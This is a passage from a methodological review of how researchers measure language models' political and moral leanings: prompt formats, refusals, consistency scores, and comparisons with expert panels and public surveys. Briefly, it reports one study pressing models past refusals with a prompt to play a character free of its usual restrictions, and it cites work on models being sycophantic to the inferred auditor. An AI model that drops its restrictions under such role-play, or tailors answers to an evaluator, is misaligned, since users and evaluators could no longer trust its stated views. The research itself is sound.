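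Each statement was sent in a separate request, with no record of earlier answers. Presenting the whole questionnaire at once is cheaper and closer to how a person would answer it, but the model may then adjust later answers to fit earlier ones. If it does, the answers to six items are not six independent pieces of evidence.

The wording includes both the item and the instructions around it. Ceron and colleagues used some instructions that asked for the model's own opinion and others that presented the task as classifying a statement. Neither type is neutral. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), even the standard prompt gives a model clues about who is asking and which answer that person would like. Since rewording can change answers, researchers can do no better than use several wordings and report the results for each.

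The order of the options matters because a model may favor whichever option comes first, or the label "A". In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options between runs, which keeps a preference for one place in the list from biasing the average. But shuffling also makes a model with such a preference look undecided, because its answers change with the order. Researchers should therefore record the order used in each run and check whether it explains the variation.

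The language of a questionnaire can change how models compare. When Levy Yeyati and colleagues compared models in pairs, four or five of the ten pairs switched order between English and Spanish or French, although some of these pairs were almost tied. Poor translation could cause such differences, so the team repeated the study with machine translations, which worded 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differently from the official version. The shifts between languages were very similar to those in the original study, with correlations of at least 0.94, so translation errors are unlikely to explain most of them.

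The number of runs determines what a study can detect. If a model refuses an item 40 percent of the time, a study with four runs has a 13 percent chance (0.6⁴) of recording no refusals. With 50 runs, the margin of error for that refusal rate is about 14 percentage points either way.

### Forced choice, probabilities and free text

In a forced-choice format, the model must pick one of the listed options. Researchers can just instruct it to do so, or also restrict its vocabulary so that it cannot produce anything else. The replies are easy to score and compare, but *Framing the Narrative* (2026) points out that the format can add effects of its own, such as a tendency to agree with any statement.

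Forced choice can also make a model state a position it would not otherwise have expressed. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. *GYROval* (2026) describes one study in which models' choices came close to random after researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In a second study, models' cultural leanings grew stronger without a fixed list of options, and a third study found fairly consistent results across formats. The review also mentions a spot check in which five of six free-text replies from GPT-4 were balanced. Six replies are too few to prove much, but they illustrate how a forced "agree" could misrepresent a model that normally explains both sides.

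Instead of asking the free speech item 50 times, a researcher can read the model's probability for each answer in one step. If "4" has a probability of 60 percent and "3" has a probability of 40 percent, the expected answer is 3.6. This method avoids sampling error and shows how strongly the model favors an answer. But some companies do not release the probabilities, and others release only those of the most likely tokens.

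The probabilities can also be misleading. A model that would begin its reply with "My answer is" gives most of the probability to "My". The five digits might share only 2 percent, which the researcher then scales up to 100. The result describes a reply that the model would almost never give. Researchers can supply the opening words, but this only partly solves the problem.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight versions of these methods. The researchers had ten models predict how individual Americans and Germans had answered political surveys, then changed the labels and order of the options to see whether the predictions stayed the same. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the largest models, kappa was 0.74 with forced choice, 0.76 with free text that the model then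 classified, and 0.27 with the probabilities of the first token.

Forced choice and similar restricted formats also gave the most accurate predictions overall. That finding does not apply to a model's own positions, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. The poor stability of first-token probabilities is more relevant, because a measurement that changes with the labels is a problem for any question.

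Free text is closest to ordinary use, because people rarely ask a chatbot for a number from 1 to 5, but someone has to turn the text into a number. Timoneda had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 do this for tens of thousands of replies. The models first sorted the replies into those that gave a view as the system's own, those that stated one side as simply correct, and refusals. A reply that described both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. The models then gave a score from 0 to 10 to each reply that took a side.

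The two models' scores correlated with each other at 0.92, but their correlation with a human coder's scores for a sample of 700 replies was 0.74. GPT-5.5 and Claude were also among the systems being tested, so Timoneda recalculated the results using each model's scores alone, and the main findings held.

### From replies to a score

Suppose that researchers put the six items of the invented index to a model 50 times each through an API. They present every item separately, reverse the order of the options in half of the runs, and require a number from 1 to 5. The model answers every time, with these results:

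| Item | Average answer, 1–5 | Rescaled, 0–1 | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | 5.0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| Refugees (reversed) | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| Humane prisons | 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Free speech (reversed) | 3.6 | 0.35 | 0.60 | −0.25 |
| Private conduct | 3.8 | 0.70 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Due process (reversed) | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

With prisons and due process at half weight, the scores add up to 3.80 out of 5, which gives an index of 76, the same as the experts'. The totals match because two differences cancel out. The model scores 94 on the humanitarian half and 58 on the liberal half, while the experts score 76 on both. Its answers are more generous than the experts' towards refugees and poor countries, and more accepting of the state banning offensive views and regulating private relationships.

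The mean absolute gap prevents this cancellation by ignoring the sign of each difference:

Gap = Σ|model's score − experts' score| / number of items

Here the gap is 0.95 / 6, or 0.16, which is about 0.6 points on the five-point scale. The model in the previous example gave the whole-number answer closest to the experts' average on each item. Its gap was only 0.07, even though its index score of 75 was further from the experts' score.

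Rescaling the answers this way assumes that the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "agree". Other questionnaires are scored without that assumption. For the Political Compass, Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave each option of each item its own number of points on the economic and social axes. They then added up the points and converted the economic total with the formula total / 8 + 0.38, whose constants came from earlier research. The average answers alone are not enough to reproduce such a score, because it also depends on how often the model chose each option.

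### Accounting for inconsistent answers

A model's answers can vary because it is undecided or because the wording changed, and an average doesn't show which. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, developed an early method for distinguishing the two. They gave 28 models, all now long out of date, 1,367 short moral scenarios with two possible actions each. In 687 scenarios one action was clearly better, such as stopping for a pedestrian. In the other 680 neither was clearly better, as when a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die.

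The model received each scenario in six forms, which combined three question templates with two orders of the actions. One template asked the model to answer A or B, another to repeat the action it preferred, and the third to say yes or no to a comparison. The model answered every form five times for the clear scenarios and ten times for the ambiguous ones, at a temperature of 1. A set of rules then matched each reply to an action, so that "I would choose A" and the full text of action A counted as the same choice.

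The share of valid replies that choose an action is its estimated likelihood for that form. Scherrer and colleagues averaged this over the six forms:

P(action) = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P₆) / 6

They then calculated two further numbers. One is the average entropy of the answers within each form, which measures how undecided the model is when the wording stays the same. The other is consistency:

Consistency = 1 − average of KL(Pₓ, P̄) over the six forms

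P̄ is the average distribution over the two actions, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution for form x is from that average.

Suppose a model always helps the mother in three of the six forms and always refuses in the other three. Its likelihood of helping is 50 percent, its entropy within each form is 0, and its consistency is 0. Another model chooses each action half the time in every form. Its likelihood of helping is also 50 percent, but its entropy and consistency are both 1. The first model's choice depends on the wording, and only the second model is undecided about the question.

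The average still depends on which forms of the question the researcher includes and how much weight each gets. Equal weights are convenient, but nobody knows how often real users would ask in each way. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that a different choice could change the result.

Peng and colleagues combined direction and consistency in a single number. They asked 43 models questions from American political surveys ten times each, and coded the replies on the most divisive topics as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. Their score is:

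Score = (N_Dem − N_Rep) / N_total × (1 − H / log₂3)

H is the entropy of the three shares and is at most log₂3, or about 1.58. A model that always takes the Democratic side scores 1, and one that always takes the Republican side scores −1. Any inconsistency moves the score towards 0.

The same formula works for the free speech item if we replace the parties with "liberal" and "illiberal". An average of 3.6 could come from 30 answers of "agree" and 20 of "neither". The direction is −0.6 and the entropy is 0.97, so the score is −0.23. This looks like a faint lean, even though the model supported a ban in 60 percent of runs and never opposed one.

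A score of 0 is even harder to interpret because, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, a model can get it either by always answering "neither" or by agreeing and disagreeing equally often. It is better to report the direction and the entropy separately.

A stricter approach is to discard items on which the model is inconsistent. Ceron and colleagues collected 239 statements from voting advice applications (websites like the Wahl-O-Mat) in seven European countries. They translated the statements into English and added three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite of each. To pass the consistency tests, a model had to, for example, take the same side on the paraphrases, the other side on the negation, and the same side when the researchers swapped the answer labels.

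The researchers collected 30 replies to every prompt and estimated a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of replies in favor. The interval had to exclude both 45 and 55 percent, which takes roughly 22 of 30 replies on the same side. Only statements that passed every test counted towards the model's political position. For each issue, such as environmental protection, that position is:

Stance = agreements / statements where agreeing supports the policy − disagreements / statements where disagreeing supports it

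In this formula, "agreements" and "disagreements" count the model's reliable answers for and against the policy, so the result runs from −1 for opposition to 1 for support. A value near 0 can mean that the answers for and against are about equal in number or that very few statements passed the tests. Ceron and colleagues therefore marked every issue on which fewer than six statements had passed.

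Filtering makes it less likely that a result reflects an accident of wording, but it also changes what the questionnaire measures. It keeps only the statements on which the model takes a firm side, so the model looks more decided than it is. If the free speech statement failed the tests, an index of humanitarian liberalism would no longer cover free speech. A study that filters its statements should report how many it kept and which ones it dropped.

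### Refusals

Even with a forced-choice format, a model may reply that it has no personal opinions. Scherrer and colleagues added an instruction not to give that kind of reply. When the ordinary prompt failed, Peng and colleagues used a second one that asked the model to play a character free of its usual restrictions. Their average response rate was still only 66 percent (45 percent for closed models and 76 percent for open ones).

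Pressing a model to answer may also change its answer. Peng and colleagues found that most models' scores under the two prompts had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and concluded that the second prompt made no meaningful difference. But when scores are positive, their cosine similarity can be high even if the model's priorities reverse. A model that scores 3 on one topic and 4 on another under one prompt, then 4 and 3 under the other, has a similarity of 0.96.

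Other researchers leave refusals out. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) shows that a test that scores only the remaining replies cannot detect whether a model refuses requests about one nationality more often than requests about another. Dropping whole questions has a similar effect. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) excludes from its main analysis any European Social Survey question that at least one model always refused. These included left–right self-placement and how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment, the two questions that people had also been least willing to answer.

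A third option is to score a refusal as the midpoint, which counts it as a moderate answer. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, DeepSeek's model refused 76 percent of the time, and scoring those refusals as 5 out of 10 makes it look quite moderate. But when it did answer, it took the liberal side with everyone except strong conservatives, to whom it gave answers that favored something close to a total ban.

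The invented index shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the model refuses the free speech item in 20 of its 50 runs, and its answers in the other 30 average 0.35. Its answers to the other five items stay the same.

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Free speech | Liberal half | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.35 | 58 | 76.0 |
| Score them as the midpoint (0.5) | 0.41 | 60 | 77.2 |
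| Drop the item | – | 73 | 86.3 |
| Score them as fully illiberal (0) | 0.21 | 52 | 73.2 |
| Score them as fully liberal (1) | 0.61 | 68 | 81.2 |

Dropping the item raises the index by ten points because free speech is the model's lowest score. The index is then higher than it would be if all 20 refusals had been perfectly liberal answers. Dropping the item also discards the 30 answers the model did give, so it is a less cautious choice than it may seem.

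The last two rows give the full range that the missing answers could produce, 73 to 81. Timoneda used a similar test, scoring every refusal at whichever end of the scale most weakened a finding. Researchers should choose their main rule before they see the answers and publish this range with the score. They should also report the 40 percent refusal rate, because readers can't learn it from the five numbers in the right-hand column.

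*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) goes further and treats refusal as a second thing to measure. It applies item response theory in two stages to 105 items. The first stage estimates the probability that a model avoids item i:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ × (τ − bᵢ)))

The model's general tendency to avoid questions is τ. As in the graded response model, bᵢ is the item's threshold and aᵢ its discrimination, but here they describe refusing. The second stage uses only the answers, coded so that higher options always point in the same political direction:

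P(option k) / P(option k − 1) = exp(aᵢ × (θ − bᵢₖ))

Here θ is the model's political position, and the second stage has its own values of a and b. *Measurement Induced Confounding* (2026) points out that a plain average of the items would treat each as an equally good indicator of that position.

If a = 1 for both items, and the thresholds were 0.41 for the free speech item and 5 for the refugee item, a model with τ = 0 would refuse the free speech item 40 percent of the time and the refugee item less than 1 percent of the time. A much more evasive model, with τ = 3, would refuse the free speech item 93 percent of the time and the refugee item 12 percent of the time. The method can therefore distinguish a model that avoids controversy in general from one that avoids a particular subject.

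Estimating so many parameters requires many respondents, and 50 runs of one model do not count as 50 respondents. The second stage also assumes that the refused answers would have followed the same pattern as the others, but a model may refuse precisely when its answer would have been unusual.

A model's refusal rate can also change over time and with its settings. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 began refusing two questions about veterinary medicine between one round of data collection and the next. It refused none of 480 requests with one setting for step-by-step reasoning, but almost all of them with two others.

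### What a study must publish

For another team to repeat a score, a study has to publish:

- the exact version of the model, whether the researchers used the API or the product, the dates, and the settings for temperature, reasoning and web search;
- every prompt word for word, including the system prompt, the answer options, their order and any translations;
- the number of runs and all the raw replies;
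- the rules or prompts for turning text into numbers, and how well the results match a human coder's;
- the refusal rate for each item, and the rule for scoring refusals;
- the direction, weight and average score of each item, and the formula that combines them;
- the reference point, with its score on each item.

A short summary for the invented model could read, "The model's index is 76 (humanitarian 94, liberal 58), with a possible range of 73 to 81. Its mean gap from the experts is 0.16, and it refused the free speech question in 20 of 50 runs."

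Even a complete record may not let others run the study again, because a company can withdraw a model or change it without changing its public name. Levy Yeyati and colleagues saved the exact model identifier returned with every reply, which at least shows when the version has changed. Once a model is gone, other researchers can still use the raw replies to recalculate its score with different weights or a different rule for refusals, but they can't test it with new wordings.

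## How closely models match expert panels

There is no published index of humanitarian liberalism, so the best evidence on how closely models match experts comes from surveys of economists, philosophers and physicists. Models are fairly good at giving a panel's most common or average answer, but bad at reproducing the range of opinion within it.

### Agreement with the most common answer

The largest comparison uses the University of Chicago panel that answered the minimum wage question in 2013, which is run by the IGM Forum (now called the Clark Center Forum). In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) collected 45,983 responses from 179 economists to 885 statements published since 2011. Most of the statements went to the forum's American panel, and the rest to its European and finance panels. Gürdal and Torul put the same statements to 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and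 DeepSeek, and told each model to answer as an expert academic economist. The results therefore measure how well the models imitate economists, and their default answers may differ.

The main measure is how often a model picks the panel's most common answer on a five-point scale. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash matched it on 65 percent of the statements, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 64 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.1, the worst performer, on 45 percent. Most misses were small. Depending on the model, 78 to 97 percent of answers were within one step of the panel's.

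Individual economists gave their own panel's most common answer only 52 percent of the time, so an exact match rate of 65 percent is relatively high. Of the 15 models, 13 scored above 52 percent. This doesn't mean that the models are better at economics than the panel, because an economist's unusual but well-founded opinion counts as a miss, while a model that always gives the conventional view scores well.

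The models differ from the economists most clearly in how strongly they agree. The economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1 percent of cases and the models in 0.1 percent. The figure for economists includes cases in which they gave no opinion, an option the models didn't have. Leaving those cases out gives a fairer comparison:

| Answer | Economists | Models | Models' written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
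| Strongly agree | 16% | 0.1% | 22% |
| Agree | 41% | 60% | 24% |
| Uncertain | 26% | 12.5% | 19% |
| Disagree | 14% | 25% | 21% |
| Strongly disagree | 4% | 3% | 14% |

Avoiding "strongly agree" would distort a model's index. A model that never strongly agrees can score at most 0.75 on each of the foreign aid, prisons and private conduct items of the invented six-item index. Even if it strongly disagreed with all three reversed items, its index could not exceed 87.5.

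Gürdal and Torul suspect that training for neutrality suppresses strong answers, so they looked for stronger views in the one or two sentences of reasoning that each model gave. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a sample justification for every option, measured how similar the model's reasoning was to each sample, and converted the similarities into probabilities. The results, in the last column of the table, could reflect either hidden conviction or noise, since a noisy method would also spread the probabilities fairly evenly over the five options. Noise is more likely, because answers derived this way matched the panel's most common answer only 28 to 38 percent of the time.

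### Settled and contested questions

The models' answers were further from the panel's when the economists disagreed more. Each extra point in the standard deviation of the economists' answers was associated with 0.43 more points of error. Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because the most common answer is a poor benchmark when only 35 or 40 percent of the panel chose it.

A model can still respond sensibly to a contested question by reporting less confidence, and the models differed a lot in how much they did this. For the same extra point of disagreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered its stated confidence by about 2.5 points out of 10, and Grok 4.1 by only 0.7.

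The models also agreed with one another far more often than the economists did. On the most contested third of the statements, two models gave the same answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for two economists. Across all the statements, models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company (69 and 71 percent). Someone who consults five chatbots about a disputed economic policy therefore gets much less than five independent opinions.

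Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested whether a model moves closer to the experts when it considers people's long-term interests. They used five policy questions on which experts largely agree: genetically modified food, school vaccination, fluoride in water, carbon emissions and free trade. They also used ten questions without such a consensus, on subjects such as immigration and universal healthcare. When they asked two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models for a yes or no, every model agreed with the experts on all five consensus questions. On the contested questions, the models mostly took the liberal side.

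The researchers then had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. In the "delegate" condition, a model predicted how each voter would vote. In the "trustee" condition, it estimated how good each outcome would be for that voter, and the researchers calculated a vote from the estimates. In one version, the model rated both outcomes from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the total for an outcome was:

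U = u₀ + α × u₁ + α² × u₂ + … + α⁵ × u₅

Here u₀ is the rating for the first five years, u₅ is the rating for the last five, and α is the weight on the future. Suppose a model rates a limit on carbon emissions at 40, 45, 50, 60, 70 and 80 for a coal miner, and rates having no limit at 55 in every period. At α = 1, the limit wins 345 to 330, so the trustee votes for it. At α = 0.5, the limit loses 89 to 108.

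With a heavy weight on the long term, average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent of voters in the delegate condition to nearly 100 percent. On contested questions, the share of votes matching the model's default position rose from 57 to 72 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4o. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent. Most of the change came from imaginary voters who were Republican or had low incomes.

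Fulay and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, in which a model acting as a trustee is closer to the experts on settled questions but more biased on contested ones. But the models already agreed with the experts on every settled question, so both results fit a simpler explanation: a model that has to judge what is good for someone relies more on its own position, whether or not experts share it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a question on which a model's default answer contradicts the experts.

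The models' judgments about the voters' interests also conflicted. When acting as trustees, the models differed on raising the minimum wage, which GPT-4o supported for 95 percent of the voters and Claude Sonnet for 28 percent. At least one model must have been wrong about what was good for many of the voters, but nobody can check which one because the voters are imaginary.

### Matching the average without the disagreement

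In the divided panel from earlier, 70 percent of the experts answer 1 on the refugee item and 30 percent answer 5. If researchers describe each expert to a model and ask it to answer in that person's place, it might answer 2 for 80 percent of them and 3 for the rest. The average would stay at 2.2 and the index at 76, but the variance would fall from 3.36 to 0.16, and the answers would no longer include the view of the large minority who want countries to be free to turn refugees away.

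Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, found a milder version of this. They started from a survey in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science had rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100. They then had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, impersonate every respondent. The prompt gave each physicist's field, type of work and experience, and each philosopher's position in the debate about whether science describes reality.

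The model's average ratings were close to the real ones, with a typical difference of 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. But the standard deviations of its ratings were too small, by about 15 points for physicists and 12 for philosophers. The physicists' real ratings often spread over the whole scale or clustered at one end, while the model's imitations formed a bell curve. The imitated respondents also contradicted themselves less than the real ones.

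Newer models' answers also vary less than those of the experts they imitate. Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and their answers to 100 questions from the PhilPapers Survey, which covers subjects from free will to capital punishment. Seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of Meta's Llama that the researchers trained further, answered for each philosopher using details such as specialties and doctoral training. On a scale from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), the philosophers' answers to a question had an average variance of 0.062, which is 1.4 to 2.4 times the models' variances of 0.026 to 0.043. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher it answered for.

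The models also exaggerated the differences between specialties. In the full 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. When the models imitated the philosophers, the gap averaged 69 points.

It may seem odd that the same models make philosophers too similar and their specialties too different, but one mechanism can produce both errors. The variance of a panel's answers has two parts:

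Total variance = variance between groups + average variance within groups

A profile identifies the group a philosopher belongs to but includes very little about how that person differs from the rest of the group. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to zero, so the model gave its most likely answer every time. If 60 percent of specialists and 40 percent of other philosophers accept a view, the most likely answer is "accept" for every specialist and "reject" for everyone else, so a gap of 20 points becomes one of 100. If the figures are 90 and 60 percent instead, the most likely answer is "accept" for everyone, and the model's answers show no disagreement.

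Some of the collapse therefore comes from how the researchers used the models. Sampling answers from a model's probabilities might restore some of the variation, but only if those probabilities are realistic. Other errors look more like real stereotypes. In four of the models' answers, philosophers of biology were much more likely than others to hold a biological view of personal identity, a link that does not appear in the 2020 survey. Further training on the 2009 PhilPapers Survey made the correlations between Llama's answers more realistic, but Llama then gave everyone the same answer on 15 questions.

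Predictions about individual philosophers were most accurate on whether other people have minds, which hardly any philosopher doubts. They were least accurate on immortality, arguments for the existence of God, politics, true contradictions and capital punishment. Because political and moral questions are among those the simulation predicts worst, these results weaken the case for replacing an expert panel with simulated experts when building a political index.

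The philosopher David Freeborn instead had models answer the 2020 PhilPapers Survey for themselves. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that he found most models often agree with one another on questions that divide philosophers. This surprised him because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models also differed from the philosophers on some questions, such as diet, where they favored vegetarian or vegan diets over eating meat.

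A model that gives only one answer can't show disagreement within a profession, though on some questions it doesn't need to. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that post-training is supposed to narrow a model's output by making it more accurate and less toxic. Users lose nothing if every chatbot confirms that genetically modified food is safe, but if they all give the same answer on capital punishment, users may never learn that the people who have studied it most carefully disagree.

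### Comparing moral reasoning

A model can match an ethicist's answers without reasoning as well as the ethicist, because people can reach the same verdict for good or bad reasons. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning directly, giving short moral dilemmas to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to ordinary people. Each had to identify the morally relevant features of the case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any missing information. Almost 600 members of the public then compared pairs of responses and picked the better one on each of the five tasks.

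The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

On 12 dilemmas from earlier publications, no model did significantly worse than ordinary people on any task. GPT-4o had the biggest advantage in identifying relevant features, where it scored 0.33 higher than ordinary people. This means that raters would prefer its response to an ordinary person's about 58 percent of the time.

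For a second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished cases with irrelevant details and little morally loaded language, and added responses from professional philosophers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying relevant features was now 0.35 below that of ordinary people, so raters would prefer its response to theirs only 41 percent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model also did significantly worse than ordinary people, while GPT-4o and the other two models did about as well as them. The philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any task.

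Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual dilemmas make models look better than they are, because the dilemmas may have been in their training data and don't require them to work out what matters. That seems right, but the comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked the best of several human responses to each case but used each model's first response.

The result for philosophers is harder to interpret. The raters had no training in ethics, so they may have missed the strengths of an expert's answer. They also agreed only modestly with one another. On average, 73 percent sided with the majority on each comparison, but random choices by eight or nine raters would give about 64 percent. The study provides some evidence that philosophers' reasoning doesn't impress the public, but much less evidence that the reasoning is no better.

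### Placing models on the experts' map

Expert ratings can also be useful when the experts never answer the questions given to the model. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on real motions: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed the preambles, which often contain persuasive language, and told the models to reply only "for" or "against" (or "abstain" in Spain). Parties had voted on the same motions, and experts in the Chapel Hill survey had rated most of those parties.

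These ratings let the researchers translate votes into positions. They fitted an equation that predicts a party's rating from its votes:

Position = b₀ + b₁ × v₁ + b₂ × v₂ + … + bₙ × vₙ

Each v is 1 for a vote in favor and −1 for a vote against, and each b is that motion's weight in predicting a party's position. With thousands of motions and no more than 15 parties per country, ordinary regression would have no unique solution, so the researchers used partial least squares, which first condenses the votes into a few patterns that vary together with the ratings. When they left out one party at a time and predicted its position from the others, the equation accounted for 81 to 97 percent of the variation in ratings. They then put the models' votes into the same equation.

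In the Netherlands, the models scored between 4 and 6 on the left–right scale. On GAL–TAN they scored about 5 to 6, far from the progressive Dutch parties at 1 to 2. In Norway they were closer to the progressive parties, including Labour and the Socialist Left. In Spain they were between the moderate left and the center, closest to the Socialists and two Catalan nationalist parties.

Chen and colleagues summarize this as center-left economics combined with liberal-progressive social values. The Dutch results don't support the description of social values, since a score of 5 or 6 on GAL–TAN is in the middle of the scale. Models that vote almost at random would also tend to cluster tightly near the middle, because their votes for and against would largely cancel out. But the votes can't have been entirely random, since they matched the votes of left-wing parties more often than those of right-wing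 parties.

Near-random voting is a real possibility because most of the models were small (seven to nine billion parameters), and the two larger commercial ones were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. Size may also affect the direction of the results. *Large Means Left* (2025) matched models with political parties and found an average left-leaning score of 9 percent for models with seven or eight billion parameters, compared with 22 percent for the largest. The method is promising, but we can probably infer little from these positions about the models most people use today.

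### Why models agree with experts

A model could match a panel because it has memorized the published results. This is a serious possibility for the Chicago economists, whose votes are all online. If memorization explained the match, a model's errors should be larger on statements published after its training data ends. Gürdal and Torul checked this for two older models, for which they had several years of later statements. The average error of Gemini 1.5 Pro rose by 0.21 points on the five-point scale, but that of Claude 3 Haiku did not detectably change. GPT-3.5 was released before the survey of physicists and philosophers of science, yet it came within nine points of their averages. Memorization may therefore help some models, but it can't explain all of the agreement.

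Another possibility is that models learn experts' opinions indirectly, from text written by educated people who share them. On the same statement, 13 of the 15 models in *Silicon Experts* were significantly more likely to agree with a Nobel laureate than with another panelist, by up to three percentage points. This small effect fits the explanation, because prominent economists write more and other people quote them more. The models also matched American economists more often than European ones, which Gürdal and Torul attribute to the dominance of American commentary in the training data. That inference is weak because only one statement went to both panels, so the European statements may have been harder.

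The most favorable explanation is that models know the evidence and draw the same conclusions from it as experts do. This would explain why they match experts best on settled questions, such as the safety of vaccines. But models that only repeated educated opinion would show the same pattern, because most educated writers also accept that vaccines are safe. A better test would use questions on which specialists disagree with other educated people. A model that sided with the specialists would probably be drawing on their evidence or arguments. Researchers could also show a model an unpublished study and check whether its answer changes as much as a specialist's does.

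Gürdal and Torul's evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion that what looks like expert judgment in models is often just a result of plentiful training data. One of the two models they tested for memorization passed, and any respondent would find it hard to match experts on contested questions.

Their skepticism is more justified for an index like humanitarian liberalism. Evidence alone can't settle any of its six items, so if a model matches the experts' score of 76, the match probably doesn't come from reasoning about the facts. More likely, people with values similar to the experts' wrote much of the model's training text, or its developer rewarded answers like the experts'.

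## Where models fall on questionnaires written for the public

Most questionnaires that researchers give to language models come from surveys of ordinary people rather than of small, unusual groups such as economists and philosophers. On these questionnaires, most models give more liberal answers than the American public. The gap varies a lot between studies and almost disappears in a large study of Swedish politics.

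### Moral priorities and ideology scales

In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1, to rank the five foundations of Moral Foundations Theory by importance. All seven put care first and fairness second, ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. The paper's title is what the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, known for the theory, replied when he saw early results.

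The researchers then gave the models a dozen established scales, on subjects such as party identification, sexism and authoritarianism. To compare scales of different lengths, they calculated:

Lean = (model's score − typical American's score) / range of the scale

The Pew Research Center's ideology scale runs from −10 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). ChatGPT picked the liberal answer to all ten questions, so it scored −10. If the typical American scores 0, ChatGPT is 10 points more liberal, which is 50 percent of the scale's 20-point range. Averaged over all the scales, ChatGPT was more liberal than the typical American by 34 percent of the range and DeepSeek by 15 percent, while Gemini had no measurable lean. The average for the seven models was 13 percent.

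The weak point is that each model estimated the "typical American" score itself. The estimates were good on the Pew scale, where they fell between 0 and 1 and the real average is about 0. For the other scales, Neuman and colleagues report only that using the midpoint instead would hardly change the results, but the public's average may not be at the midpoint.

The models' training data may also have included discussions of famous scales, so the researchers wrote a new index on seven current controversies. Each item offers a choice between existing policy and a liberal or conservative change. The models chose the liberal change almost every time. But only one of the seven subjects, immigration, clearly belongs to humanitarian liberalism, and four (gun control, health care, taxation and welfare) fall outside it.

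*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* has a better baseline, because it uses 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour that a national sample of Americans had already rated. Its author, Peter Kirgis, asked 21 models to rate how wrong each behaviour was, from 0 to 4. The examples include a boy laughing at an amputee (a violation of care), a man telling his fiancée to switch to his political party (a violation of liberty), and a girl taking the car against her father's orders (a violation of authority).

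On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity more leniently. The gap was largest for loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models differed from the public in the same direction as the smaller ones, but by more.

These results are only indirect evidence about both parts of humanitarian liberalism, because the cases concern private behaviour. Someone who condemns mocking an amputee may still want to turn refugees away. The care ratings also probably don't measure care alone, because models that were strict about care tended to be strict about sanctity and authority too, and not especially strict about fairness. Kirgis attributes this to companies' efforts to prevent toxic output, which could make a model condemn anything unpleasant.

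### Comparisons with countries and voters

In mid-2026 The Economist gave 25 models questions from the World Values Survey. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) describes the results, which place models and countries on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression. Western liberal democracies are mostly secular and high on self-expression, and most of the models were more secular and higher on self-expression than those countries. Grok was also high on self-expression but more traditional than nearly every country.

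Only the self-expression axis is very informative about humanitarian liberalism. A devout relief worker could fully support refugees and religious freedom and still score as traditional on the other axis.

The magazine also compared the models with American voters from 2020, using questions on economic and social issues. Every model was much closer to Joe Biden's voters than to Donald Trump's.

How large such a gap looks depends on which public the models are compared with, since an answer that is left of center in the United States may be ordinary in Canada. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that Transformer Lab, a Toronto company, found leading models closer to Canadian than to American opinion on a range of social and political questions.

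### Combining several methods

A lean on a forced-choice quiz might not appear in ordinary writing. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, combined four measurements of 20 chat models:

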